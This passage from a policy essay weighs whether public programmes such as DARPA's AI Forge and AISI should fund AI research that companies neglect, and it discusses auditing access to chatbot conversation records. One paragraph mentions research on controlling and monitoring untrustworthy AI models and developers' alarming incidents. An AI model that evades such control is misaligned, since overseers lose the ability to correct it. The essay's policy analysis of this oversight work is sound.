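The claim is most convincing for research that has no ordinary customer, such as AI Forge's work on military agents and CAISI's tests of Chinese models. An American company may study its foreign rivals for its own purposes, but buyers would have reason to distrust its published findings.

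Developers neglect many other subjects only temporarily. In May 2025 AISI wrote that frontier developers had only minimal measures for controlling untrustworthy models. In October 2026 Google devoted part of its safety report to AI control, including monitoring and prevention. The report shows how quickly a topic can stop being neglected, though it is not evidence that AISI caused the change, since developers also had alarming incidents of their own to learn from. A programme that chooses subjects because developers neglect them needs to review its choices fairly often, which supports DARPA's plan to revise its challenges every six months.

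DARPA hopes companies will take over this research. It says AI Forge aims to make these problems less risky to work on, so that frontier developers have a practical way to invest in them. If that works, an observer in 2028 will find companies and universities studying the same problems and may conclude that the public money was unnecessary. To tell success from waste, DARPA would need a record of what companies were doing at the start, which its guide doesn't include.

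The claim is also partly persuasive where companies do the research but others have no good reason to trust it. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities find it increasingly hard to reproduce or contest work on private models. They think universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and concentrate on judging the quality and reproducibility of what others produce. For a public laboratory, that would mean deliberately repeating some company research. This work would look like duplication in a table of topics, but it is useful because it repeats what companies have done.

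It is less clear whether public programmes make up for the lack of published research on AI in use. Early access to models, which Britain and the United States quarrelled over in 2026, would not help much with this research. A researcher studying whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier needs to follow users over time or see records of their conversations with it. Strauss and colleagues suggest giving verified academics limited samples of such records, with private details protected. Under their proposal, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. Companies would get some legal protection in return, because otherwise any record they shared might be used as evidence against them.

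The proposal would be difficult to carry out. Chatbot conversations can be extremely personal, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote them. Companies would also have to keep comparable records, or researchers could not tell whether one product was more harmful than another. AISI could start smaller, such as by asking several developers to run the same analysis on their own records and send it only the totals. This would let AISI choose the research question, though it would have to trust the developers' calculations.
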